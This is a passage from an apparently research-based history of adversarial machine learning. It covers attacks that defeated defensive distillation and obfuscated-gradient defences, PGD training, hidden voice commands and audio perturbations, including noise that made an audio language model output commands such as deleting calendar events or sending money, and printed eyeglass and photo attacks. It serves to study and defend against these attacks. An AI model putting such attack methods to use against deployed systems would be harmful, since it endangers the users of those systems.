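| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

At a temperature of 100, only four of the 900 attempts on MNIST succeeded. The defence seemed to have little effect on accuracy on ordinary images. At a temperature of 20, accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10.

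At a temperature of 1, the second network learned from recorded probabilities but gained little or no protection. The researchers also trained a digit network on labels they had softened by hand, giving 0.9 to the correct digit and a small equal value to each of the others. The attack still succeeded 86% of the time. They concluded that the network needed information about which digits resemble each other. But the CIFAR-10 network's outputs were already fairly soft at a temperature of 1, with a top probability averaging only 0.72, and the attack still worked. The protection therefore seems to have come from the temperature itself.

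Papernot and colleagues had tested only one attack, and said L-BFGS or the fast gradient sign method might still work. They were more confident about attackers who knew of the defence, writing that it was "not clear" how such an attacker could adapt.

### How large scores hide the gradient

During training, the network divides its scores by the temperature, T, before passing them to the softmax. To become confident at a temperature of 100, it has to learn scores about 100 times larger than usual. When the temperature returns to 1, the softmax receives these larger scores at full size.

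With two labels, the slope of the leading label's probability p is p(1 − p) times the slope of the score gap. Here is what happens to one pixel when every score becomes 100 times larger:

| | Plain network | Scores 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two scores | 5 | 500 |
| Slope of the gap for this pixel | −20 | −2,000 |
| p(1 − p) | 0.0066 | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ |
| Slope of the probability | −0.13 | −1.4 × 10⁻²¹⁴ |
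| Change to the pixel that closes the gap | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The 32-bit arithmetic normally used for neural networks rounds anything smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero. A gradient attack on the second network therefore computes only zeros, which don't show how to change the image. But the last row is the same for both networks, so the change needed to cause an error is no larger than before.

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of a network's scores summed to an average of 5.8 for a plain network and 482 for one distilled at a temperature of 100. L-BFGS failed on the distilled network because the network's gradients had rounded to zero. L-BFGS worked again if the attacker divided the scores by the temperature before the softmax.

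The original paper already contained signs of this. Only 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰ without distillation, compared with 7,908 after distillation at a temperature of 100. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence of a smoother network. They also reported an average confidence of 81.06% at a temperature of 20, counting every wrong answer as zero. Since the network was right on 81.39% of images, its average confidence in its correct answers must have been above 99%.

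Rounding doesn't explain every failure. Dividing the scores by the temperature did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and Carlini and Wagner could not say why. Both versions of the saliency-map attack also failed. The version that uses probabilities, which the distillation paper had tested, runs into the same vanishing gradients. Carlini and Wagner thought the version that uses raw scores failed because it gives unlikely labels too much weight, and that larger scores made this worse. That can't be the full reason, because multiplying every score by the same number would not change how the attack ranks pixels.

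### Getting past the defence with a substitute

A defence of this kind hides useful gradients but doesn't remove the network's errors. Papernot and colleagues named this gradient masking in their 2016 paper on black-box attacks, and tested their own defence for it by distilling digit-recognition networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. The fast gradient sign method failed when they applied it directly to these networks. It succeeded at every temperature when they made the examples on a substitute network, which was trained only on the target's labels and so still had ordinary gradients.

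They then tried the same attack on networks that had undergone adversarial training, using fast-gradient-sign examples made at every training step. The table compares attack examples made using the target network with those made using a substitute.

| ε in training | ε in the attack | Success, made on the target | Success, made on a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
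| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

Examples made on the substitute fooled the network trained at 0.15 more often than examples made with full knowledge of that network, so the training had partly hidden the gradients. Training at 0.3 stopped almost all attacks of the same size from either source. Papernot and colleagues concluded that training against larger changes was a more promising defence than making the network insensitive to tiny ones. But all these attacks took a single gradient step, so the 1.31% is weak evidence that the network was hard to fool.

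Their attempt to protect a model on Google's prediction service went worse. The service did not let them add new adversarial examples at every step, so they added large batches from time to time. The resulting model misclassified 8.75% of ordinary digits and, once the substitute had been trained for six rounds, all of the altered ones.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

L-BFGS had looked for an image that kept two numbers small, the size of the change and the training error for the target label. Carlini and Wagner kept this plan and reconsidered its parts. Their attack is white-box and targeted, and it minimises

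‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where δ is the perturbation, c sets the balance between the two terms, and f is a function that reaches zero when the network returns the target label t. They compared seven choices of f. One of the best, and the one they adopted, was

f(x′) = max(0, largest Zᵢ for i ≠ t − Zₜ)

where Z stands for the raw scores, before the softmax. If the network gives 3 a score of 9 and the target label, 7, a score of 2, then f is 7. Once the target has caught up, f is zero and only the size of the change matters.

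Using raw scores made a large difference even on plain networks. With random targets on MNIST, this formula succeeded every time with raw scores and 44% of the time with probabilities. Attacks using the ordinary training error also succeeded every time, but their changes were about 25% larger.

Probabilities work poorly in the attack because no single c suits the whole search. Near the original image, changing the pixels barely changes the probabilities, so c must be huge for the attack to make any progress. Close to the target label, the probabilities change sharply with the pixels, and a huge c then leaves the size of the change with almost no influence on the search. In one measurement, the slope of the probability was about half a million times steeper at the adversarial example than at the original image, while the target's raw score rose almost linearly between the two.

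This is also why distillation doesn't stop the attack. If every score becomes 100 times larger, so do f and its slope, and a c that is 100 times smaller restores the original balance. The attack finds that c automatically because it searches for the smallest value that still produces the target label. For each image, the L2 attack halves the range of possible values 20 times, taking up to 10,000 gradient steps each time. In a test on MNIST, the smallest working c gave a change within 5% of the best one in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

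### Keeping pixels in range

The box-constrained version of L-BFGS keeps pixels between 0 and 1 by itself, but Carlini and Wagner wanted to use Adam, a faster method that keeps a running average of recent gradients. Cutting a pixel back to the limit after each step can upset that average, because the next step starts from a point the method did not choose. They therefore let the attack change a different number, w, for each pixel, and computed the pixel from it:

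xᵢ + δᵢ = ½ (tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel lies between 0 and 1. A w of 0 gives a pixel of 0.5, a w of 1 gives 0.88, and a w of 3 gives 0.998. The attack can give w any value without producing an invalid image. At the end, it rounds each pixel to one of the 256 brightness levels.

This change of variable mattered much less than the choice of f. With raw scores and random targets, it gave an average L2 norm of 3.47, compared with 3.41 when the researchers instead clipped pixel values to the allowed range after each step.

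### Three versions for three norms

The formula above is for the L2 norm. For L0, Carlini and Wagner ran the L2 attack repeatedly, freezing the least useful pixels each time. This procedure outperformed the saliency-map attack.

The L∞ norm needed another adjustment. It depends only on the largest change, so the gradient pushes down one pixel and ignores a second that is almost as large. The second then becomes the largest, and the search can swing back and forth between them. Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ:

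Σᵢ max(0, |δᵢ| − τ)

The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack finds an example with all its changes below τ, it lowers τ by 10% and tries again, so all the large changes shrink together.

On ImageNet, with random target labels, the L∞ attack succeeded on all 1,000 test photographs with an average maximum change of 0.006, or about 1.5 brightness levels. The fast gradient sign method reached the chosen label for only 2% of them. Carlini and Wagner wrote that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of one level, was enough to produce any desired label. Their averages were slightly larger than that, rising to about 2.5 levels for the hardest labels they tried, but changes of this size are also invisible.

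### Results on distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner trained networks with the same layouts as those in the distillation paper and used a temperature of 100, which had given the best protection. All three attacks succeeded on every image. The table gives the average size of the change to the image for random target labels.

| Norm | MNIST, plain | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, distilled |
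|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

They concluded that distillation had added almost no value. That slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where the necessary L2 change nearly doubled. But an L2 change of 0.60 across a CIFAR-10 image typically alters each value by only about three brightness levels, so the defence still failed in practice.

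They also repeated the experiment with different temperatures on MNIST. The saliency-map attack became less successful as the temperature rose, as in the original paper, but with the new L2 attack, the size of the change needed to cause an error had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

Carlini and Wagner's second method made examples on a plain network and then tested them on the distilled one. They changed f so that the target label had to beat every other label by a margin κ. Between two plain MNIST networks trained on separate halves of the data, nearly all examples transferred once κ reached 20. The distilled network was slightly harder to fool, but at a κ of 40, which required a larger change to the input, every example fooled it. They recommended testing any proposed defence with both a strong direct attack and high-confidence examples made on an unprotected network.

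*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that the researchers who developed defensive distillation published a follow-up that dealt with the numerical problems. It notes that defensive distillation can be seen as gradient masking, but lists it separately because it was so popular.

### Seven more defences that hid their gradients

By 2018 researchers routinely tested new defences against attacks with many gradient steps, and several defences seemed to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine papers accepted at that year's ICLR conference that claimed resistance to white-box attacks without proving it. One of the nine proposed a detector for adversarial examples rather than a defence in the strict sense. Seven of the nine relied on gradients that were missing, random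 or numerically useless. New attacks broke six of these seven completely and the other partly, within the limits each paper had set on the attacker.

The table shows four of the seven, with the share of images that the network still classified correctly under attack.

| Defence | How it works | Original claim | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Rewrites each pixel value as a row of 1s and 0s | 80% | 30% |
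| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing | Enlarges and pads the image by random amounts | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards what a generative model considers likely | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.67 leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues ran the image through the real encoding to get the network's answer, but used a smooth approximation of the encoding to calculate the gradient. For defences that clean up an image, the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing, because the cleaned image looks much like the original. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but following it over many steps still leads to an image that the network misclassifies.

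This trick also worked on PixelDefend. The PixelDefend paper had ruled out a full attack because the cleaning process involves so many calculations in sequence that the gradient fades before it reaches the pixels. The new attack skipped those calculations when computing the gradient.

Defences that used randomness required a different attack. When a network randomly resizes each image, its gradient changes with the size, so a step that helps the attack at one size may not help at another. Athalye and colleagues therefore averaged the gradients over many random draws and followed the average. "Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed the resizing defence, had dismissed such an attack as computationally impossible. The attack made the network give the attacker's chosen label on every test image, even when success required the network to be wrong ten times out of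 ten. Averaging ten gradients per step was enough to defeat another defence, which randomly switches neurons off and had been tested only against a single gradient step.

The attack partly failed against one defence, Defense-GAN, which replaces a digit with the closest one that an image generator can produce. A perfect version would give no protection, because the generator can itself produce digits that the network misclassifies. In practice, the search for the closest digit is imprecise, which disrupted the attack and limited its success rate to 45%.

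Several of the original papers contained warnings. Against the thermometer network, examples transferred from another model cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack had only reached 80%. As in the test of adversarial training at 0.15, the attacker with less information did better. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of hidden gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
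- Random guessing within the allowed range finds errors that the gradient attack misses.
- Allowing a larger change doesn't increase the attack's success.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the change. It should then always succeed, because the attacker could replace the image entirely.

These signs can expose a bad test, but their absence doesn't prove that a defence works, because a defence has to stop every permitted attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. Athalye and colleagues therefore ask defenders to design an attack specifically against their own finished method. They also reject limits on the attacker's computing time, since slowing an attack from one second to ten doesn't make the network more robust.

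### Projected gradient descent

One of the two defences without hidden gradients came from MIT. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used adversarial training, but with a stronger attack than the fast gradient sign method. The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats a small step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ))

α is the size of the step, and Π moves any pixel that has gone more than ε from its original value back to that limit. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, with an ε of 0.1 and an α of 0.04. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the pixel moves to 0.54, then 0.58, then 0.60, because 0.62 exceeds the limit. The attack calculates a new gradient at every step, so it can change direction when the gradient does and find mistakes that a single step misses.

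Mądry and colleagues described attack and defence as one problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights, L is the training error and y is the correct label. The attacker solves the inner part by looking for the most damaging change to each image. The training program solves the outer part by adjusting the weights to reduce the error on those damaged images. In practice, it runs PGD on each batch of training images and then takes an ordinary training step on the results. Goodfellow and colleagues had averaged the errors on original and altered images, but here the network learns only from the altered ones.

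If the training error were small for every allowed change, no attack within the limit could succeed. But PGD may miss the worst change. To see how often this might happen, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The attacks ended in many places far apart, but with very similar errors and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, so a network trained against PGD would resist all such attacks. The experiment makes this plausible but does not prove it, and they acknowledged that a rare, much more damaging change could still exist.

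Their networks classified 89% of MNIST digits and 46% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. Against examples transferred from other networks, accuracy was above 95% on MNIST and 64% on CIFAR-10. They found that a network needs much more capacity to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images, because the boundaries between labels have to be more complicated. They published the networks and invited other researchers to attack them.

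In their review, Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the claimed accuracy of PGD training, and measured 47% on CIFAR-10 with an ε of 0.031, about eight brightness levels. The other surviving defence also used adversarial training, but its claimed accuracy was much lower. It kept only 15% accuracy at an ε of 0.015, where PGD training gives more than 70%. Adding PixelDefend to PGD training brought no benefit, and the 30% accuracy of thermometer encoding was lower than that of adversarial training alone.

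### What adversarial training protects against

Mądry and colleagues wrote that their results suggested secure neural networks were "within reach", but their CIFAR-10 result hardly supports this. An attacker could still fool the network on more than half of the photographs with changes of eight brightness levels, even though the collection had only ten labels.

The training also takes about eleven gradient calculations per weight update instead of one, if PGD takes ten steps. Athalye and colleagues noted that adversarial training had proved difficult on ImageNet, and that training only against L∞ changes gives limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

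Researchers nevertheless still commonly use PGD in adversarial training, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard attack for testing defences. Results from 2026 suggest that adversarial training makes some attacks much harder but does little against others. It stopped most of the GuidedRay attack's attempts to force a chosen label on CIFAR-10 images, but on most images, the attack that alters 50 pixels per photograph still fooled ImageNet networks trained to resist attacks.

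## Voice commands hidden in noise (2016–2018)

A phone with a voice assistant picks up any sound near it, so an attacker can give it commands through a loudspeaker. The owner would normally hear the command and cancel it. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) tried to make commands that a machine would recognise but a person would not. The eight researchers, from Berkeley and Georgetown, built on a method that the Georgetown group had proposed a year earlier in *Cocaine Noodles* (Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues, 2015).

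A person hears these commands as noise, not as a harmless sentence, so they are closer to the noise-filled picture that a network labelled a television than to the altered panda.

### How a recogniser reduces sound to features

A digital recording is a list of samples, each giving the height of the sound wave at one moment. A speech recogniser cuts the list into short overlapping frames and reduces each frame to a few numbers, called features. CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser, uses frames of 410 samples, or about 26 milliseconds, and starts a new one every 10 milliseconds. It processes each frame in four steps:

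1. Weaken the low frequencies and fade the two ends of the frame.
2. Measure the energy at 257 frequencies, discarding the relative timing of the waves.
3. Add up the energies within each of 40 frequency bands and take the logarithm of each total.
4. Apply a second frequency transform to the 40 logarithms and keep the first 13 results.

Nearly all recognisers of the time used some version of this procedure, the mel-frequency cepstral transform. Because it turns 410 numbers into 13, many different sounds have the same features. For example, if a band contains two frequencies with energies of 5 and 1, swapping the energies changes the sound but leaves the band's total at 6. An attacker can therefore keep the features while discarding details that people need to follow speech.

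### Commands for Google's phone assistant

In the black-box version, a program computes the features of a spoken command and then turns them back into sound, adding noise. The attacker plays the result to the recogniser. If the recogniser misses the command, the attacker adjusts the program to keep more detail. If it recognises the command but a person can still understand the sound, the attacker removes more detail.

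Carlini and colleagues tested three commands on a Samsung Galaxy S4 and an iPhone 6, both running Google Now, Google's assistant. They played the commands through loudspeakers about three metres away in a conference room. The commands measured 88 decibels at the phones, against 73 decibels of recorded noise from places such as a casino and a shopping mall. Paid workers on Mechanical Turk transcribed the commands, and four of the researchers judged whether each transcription had the right meaning.

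| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, obfuscated | People, normal | People, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

Only "OK Google" clearly succeeded, and by itself it just wakes the assistant. "Call 911" failed because people recognized the obfuscated version better than the phones did. The researchers had thought it unintelligible, but they already knew what it said, which makes garbled speech much easier to follow. They suggested that an attacker could avoid this mistake by testing obfuscated commands on people who don't know what they say.

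Across the three commands, the phones recognised 60% of the obfuscated versions and 85% of the normal ones. In quieter conditions the obfuscated commands often worked at least 80% of the time. Recognition failed when the loudspeaker was more than 3.5 metres away or the command was less than 5 decibels louder than the background. The workers could replay each recording and earned a bonus for correct answers, so a phone's owner who hears a command once would probably understand less than the workers did.

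### Commands made for a known recogniser

The white-box attack targeted Sphinx, whose workings are public. Sphinx uses a hidden Markov model, an older statistical method, rather than a neural network. The model divides each phoneme, or basic speech sound, into a beginning, a middle and an end, and Sphinx searches for the sequence of these states that best fits the features.

The researchers first used gradient descent to find sounds with the same features as a spoken command, but the results were no better than those of the black-box attack. They then stopped trying to match a particular recording and accepted any features that fit the right sequence of states. They picked the best-scoring features for each state and searched for audio that would produce them, 160 new samples at a time.

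They also made the phonemes very short. A phoneme in ordinary speech may last a dozen frames, but Sphinx needs only three, one for each state. They aimed for four frames per phoneme and used more only for words that Sphinx got wrong. Sphinx recognised over 90% of the generated phrases when it received them as audio files.

The attack failed at first when the files were played through a loudspeaker, partly because the sound contained spikes too sudden for it to reproduce. The researchers penalised such spikes and made playback part of the search. Their program played a candidate sound, recorded it, measured how its features had changed and corrected the target by the difference. After 32 hours it had produced a version of "okay google, take a picture" lasting about one second. The other two commands were "okay google, text 12345" and "okay google, browse to evil.com". In their conference slides,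 Carlini and colleagues cited texting a premium-rate number as an example of what an attacker might want to do.

Sphinx recognised the picture command 82 of the 100 times it was played, with the loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone and almost no background noise. These conditions were much easier than those in the phone test, and the researchers had tuned the sound to that loudspeaker. They judged that only one of 377 human transcriptions of the white-box commands had the right meaning, compared with 74% of transcriptions of normal commands. When they put a hidden command between two spoken phrases, only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it.

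### The 90% figure in the press

According to Popular Science's *Fooling the machine*, Carlini said the attack activated open-source recognisers, Siri and Google Now more than 90% of the time. The paper supports that figure only for Sphinx with audio files. On Google Now, one command had a success rate above 90%, but the average was 60%. The paper reports no test of Siri, and its iPhone test used Google's app. Carlini may have been describing unpublished tests.

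The article also says that the researchers made the attacks over 90% less effective by retraining the recognisers. The paper doesn't describe any retraining, although it reports a separate detector with a high success rate.

### Alerts, speaker checks and filters

The simplest defence is for the phone to beep, vibrate or flash when it accepts a command. Carlini and colleagues expected owners to get used to such alerts and ignore them, as people do with other security warnings, but did not test this. They also considered whether an attacker could cancel the beep by playing the opposite sound wave. To remove 90% of a 1,000-hertz beep, the attacker would have to position the loudspeaker to within about three inches, and would have to cancel the beep at both of the owner's ears.

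A phone could instead ask for a spoken answer to an audio CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for computers. But Google's speech recogniser perfectly transcribed more than half of the puzzles from one provider and more than two thirds from another. People also often find these puzzles difficult, so this defence would inconvenience owners without reliably stopping attackers.

The researchers discussed speaker recognition but didn't test it against hidden commands. It sometimes rejects the device's owner, requires voice samples from everyone in a household, and can't protect a public kiosk that has no samples of its users' voices. An attacker with recordings of the owner might also be able to imitate the owner's voice.

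They tested a filter that discards samples at random before recognition. Obfuscated commands contain little spare information, so discarding samples should harm them more than normal speech. Keeping 80% of the samples cut recognition of obfuscated commands from 41.74% to 7.49%, but lowered accuracy on normal commands by 14.35%. Keeping 92% lowered accuracy on normal commands by only 1.06%, but 26.60% of the obfuscated ones still worked. These figures don't support the claim in the paper's summary that filters can be tuned to permit normal audio while "effectively eliminating" hidden commands.

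A detector that used logistic regression on general properties of the sound, such as how its energy varies, did better. It caught 99.8% of black-box commands while wrongly rejecting 0.2% of normal ones, but caught only 69.3% of white-box commands, which it had not seen in training. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker might design commands to get past the filter or the detector, but they didn't try this. Attacks of that kind later broke most of the image defences.

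### Changing what ordinary speech says

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, started from an ordinary recording instead of a command. They changed it slightly, so that it should still sound like the original, but made a speech recogniser transcribe it as a sentence they had chosen. Their white-box attack targeted Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a neural network.

For each of 50 frames per second, DeepSpeech gives a probability to every letter, to a space and to a blank. A program turns a sequence of these characters into text by merging repeats and then deleting the blanks. If a dash stands for a blank, "aab––b" becomes "abb". Many sequences, called alignments, give the same text, because each letter can begin earlier or later and last for more or fewer frames. The probability of a whole sentence is the sum over all its alignments:

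P(sentence) = Σ over alignments π of [ y₁(π₁) · y₂(π₂) · … ]

where yᵢ(πᵢ) is the probability that the network gives to the alignment's character in frame i. With two frames, the text "a" has three alignments: "aa", "a–" and "–a". If the first frame gives "a" 60% and the blank 40%, and the second gives each 50%, then the probability of "a" is 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.80.

The loss is the negative logarithm of this sum, here about 0.22. Developers train such networks with the same loss, called connectionist temporal classification. It lets an attacker aim for a sentence without first deciding when each letter should occur. Carlini and Wagner computed the gradient of the loss for every sample in the recording, working back through the feature extraction. They also limited the perturbation's loudness and lowered the limit after each success. As in their image attacks, the search balanced the size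 of the perturbation against the loss. In *Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses*, Carlini (2018) treats the image and speech attacks as applications of one framework.

They measured loudness in decibels, as 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the largest sample, and subtracted the original recording's value from the perturbation's. If the recording peaks at 10,000 and the perturbation at 282, the difference is −31 decibels. A more negative difference means a quieter perturbation.

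The researchers took 100 clips of speech and chose ten wrong sentences for each. The attack produced the exact sentence every time, with an average distortion of −31 decibels, roughly the gap between a quiet room's background noise and a person talking. The 95% range was −15 to −45 decibels. At −15 decibels, the perturbation's peak is 18% of the recording's, which may well be audible, but the paper reports no listening test. The measure compares only the two peaks, so one loud word can make a change seem faint even if people could hear it in the pauses.

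A second version brought the average down to −38 decibels. The ordinary loss keeps strengthening letters that are already correct, so the new version kept the alignment found by the first attack and worked only on the frames that were still wrong. But these examples were guaranteed to work only with a simple decoder that takes the most likely character in each frame. A decoder that compares several alignments often returned something close to, but not exactly, the chosen sentence.

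The attack could also make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as a chosen sentence, with added noise 20 decibels quieter than the music, or return nothing for a spoken sentence, with noise more than 45 decibels quieter than the speech. Silencing speech is easier because the attacker doesn't have to make the system produce new letters.

The fast gradient sign method could cause transcription errors but could not produce a chosen sentence. The loss fell at first and then levelled off, which Carlini and Wagner took as evidence that linearity explains less about audio than about images. But one gradient step rarely produces a chosen label on ImageNet photographs either, so the contrast between audio and images is weaker than it seems.

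### Do attacks through the air work now?

Of the two Berkeley attacks, the hidden voice commands worked through a loudspeaker but sounded like noise. The altered recordings were meant to sound like normal speech, but Carlini and Wagner wrote that these recordings stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone. Even faint random noise could make the basic versions fail. Making examples that withstood such noise took about 10 decibels more distortion, and surviving MP3 compression took about 15.

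Attacks through the air now succeed against several speech models, with the clearest results on models whose weights are public. Progress began soon after 2018. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) tried to make noise-like commands that did not depend on one recogniser or one set of loudspeakers and microphones. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes Devil's Whisper, a black-box attack from 2020 that worked through the air by combining a substitute model trained on queries with a stronger recogniser that the attacker knew in full.

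Hiding a chosen sentence inside normal-sounding audio is still difficult. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) adapted the DeepSpeech attack to a newer open model. He optimised the sound across more than 700 simulated rooms so that it would work in different rooms. He also penalised any part of the change that people would hear over the original sound. The best version took 11.5 hours to make and produced the exact sentence in four of ten playings, but people still heard it as noise. No playing succeeded without the room simulation.

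Increasing the masking penalty unexpectedly raised the success rate from 0% to 40%. That may be because the search ran for 11.5 hours instead of one, rather than because quieter changes survive playback better.

An attacker can play a short sound just before the speech instead of altering the speech itself. In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) made sounds of about one second that work whatever the person says next and resemble everyday noises such as notification tones and car horns. One kind inserts chosen words at the start of the transcript, and another replaces the whole transcript. On 13 open-source models, insertion succeeded 97.6% of the time with audio files and 91.5% through the air, while replacement succeeded 93.4% and 89.5% of the time. Shen (2025) notes in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* that an earlier prefix attack could make Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, stop transcribing,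 but Liu, Innuganti and Yan list that attack as tested only on files.

An attacker can garble a transcript without choosing a sentence to replace it. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports a test with 100 recorded sentences, played indoors through a loudspeaker at one fixed volume and captured on smartphones. The word error rate, the number of wrong, missing or extra words divided by the number spoken, was 7.45% for the originals and 78.23% for the altered versions. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) found that instructions played over a user's speech generally worked less well on AI agents when they came from further away or from the side.

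Some newer assistants feed sound directly into a large language model. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Maryland attacked one such model, Qwen2-Audio, with full access to its weights. Two-second bursts of noise, supplied as audio files, made it output "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events" or "Hey Qwen, send money to X" every time. They then played noise from a laptop and recorded it on an iPhone. Success rose from 0% to 100% when they allowed for playback by including random time shifts, added noise and missing frequency bands in the search.

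The 100% figure comes from ten outputs sampled from the model, not from tests in ten rooms, and the paper does not give the distance between the devices. The model only wrote the words, because it was not connected to an assistant that could delete events or send money. Telling the model to ignore background noise did not help.

Three simple kinds of processing each cut the recorded noise's success rate to 0%: changing the sampling rate by 20%, applying noise reduction at full strength, and compressing the sound with EnCodec, a neural audio compressor. Weaker noise reduction had no effect. Sadasivan and colleagues did not measure how much these steps would harm the recognition of normal speech. They expected an attacker who knew about a defence to include it in the search for effective noise, as they had done with time shifts.

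## Eyeglasses and road signs (2016–2018)

In 2016 Allison Bishop, a security researcher at Columbia University, told Popular Science that she doubted adversarial examples threatened driverless cars. The researchers who had fooled a traffic-sign classifier with altered image files thought an attacker could feed such images straight into the car's vision system or put the perturbation on the sign. Bishop said that anyone who controls the camera's feed doesn't need a subtle trick: "You can just show it a stop sign." She also doubted that the low-resolution cameras in driverless cars could pick up such slight distortions on a real sign.

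The first half of her objection is hard to answer for attacks on image files, because an attacker who can change those files has simpler options. Whether adversarial examples matter for cars therefore depends on what an attacker can do by changing only an object in front of the camera.

### Photographs of printed images

For *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed altered ImageNet photographs on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. Their software cropped each image from the photograph and ran it through Inception v3, the classifier they had used to make the alterations. They worked indoors and pointed the phone roughly straight at the page, but did not control the lighting or distance carefully.

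The researchers tried three white-box attacks: the fast gradient sign method, a version that repeats it in steps of one brightness level, and a similar repeated attack that aims for the label the network ranks least likely. They did nothing to prepare the images for printing. The table shows the share of successful adversarial examples that the network still misclassified after they were printed and photographed.

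| Largest change, in brightness levels | One step | Repeated steps | Repeated steps, least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.9% | 28.3% | 17.9% |
| 4 | 53.3% | 47.6% | 9.7% |
| 8 | 66.7% | 47.9% | 13.7% |
| 16 | 87.5% | 59.6% | 27.8% |

Each figure comes from a sample of at most 102 images, and any wrong label counts as survival, even for the attack that aimed for a particular label. Printing and photography also cause mistakes by themselves. With one-step changes of 16 levels, the network correctly classified 36.4% of the photographed adversarial images and 79.8% of the photographed originals. With changes of two levels, the rates were closer, at 54.5% and 65.7%, so many of the apparent survivals may be ordinary errors.

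The one-step attack, the crudest tested, survived printing and photographing best. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that repeated steps produce finer patterns, which a printer and camera destroy more easily. In separate tests on image files, changing the brightness or contrast undid less than 5% of the one-step examples, while blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the repeated-step examples. When only images that the network had misclassified with at least 80% confidence were used, the repeated-step attack's survival rate after printing fell from 59.6% to 40.0% at 16 levels.

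The experiment shows that an attacker doesn't need access to the camera's feed. But the phone was close to the page, and the perturbation covered the whole picture, including the background, which nobody could alter on a real road. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that these printed images seem to work only with small variations in lighting, distance and angle.

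*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment and reports a worse result for attacks that did not allow for printing and photography. Printing destroyed ordinary one-step and multi-step perturbations of up to 16 levels. When the attack used the network's outputs on real photographs of the prints, accuracy fell to zero in many cases. The test used only six images, but it suggests that faint patterns can survive a printer and a good phone camera if the attacker plans for both. It did not cover a car's camera filming a distant sign.

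### Frames that look like another face

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (October 2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues abandoned invisible changes. When they altered a whole face digitally, an average change of 1.7 brightness levels per pixel made a recognition network fail. But printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, so they concluded that an attacker was unlikely to reproduce such faint changes on a real face. This supports Bishop's doubt about faint patterns.

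They instead printed brightly patterned paper fronts for ordinary eyeglass frames. The frames covered about 6.5% of the face image, and printing a pair cost about 22 cents. The researchers tested dodging, where the network takes the wearer for anyone else, and impersonation, where it must take the wearer for one chosen person. Both were white-box attacks. For impersonation, the attack minimises

Σₓ loss(x + r, t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

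where r is the pattern on the frames, t is the person to impersonate, and x runs over a set of photographs of the wearer. Adding up the loss over many photographs favours a pattern that works for different poses. The program also moved the frames by up to three pixels and turned them by up to four degrees at each step, because real glasses shift on the face.

TV stands for total variation, which measures how abruptly the colours change:

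TV(r) = Σ √[(rᵢⱼ − rᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (rᵢⱼ − rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²]

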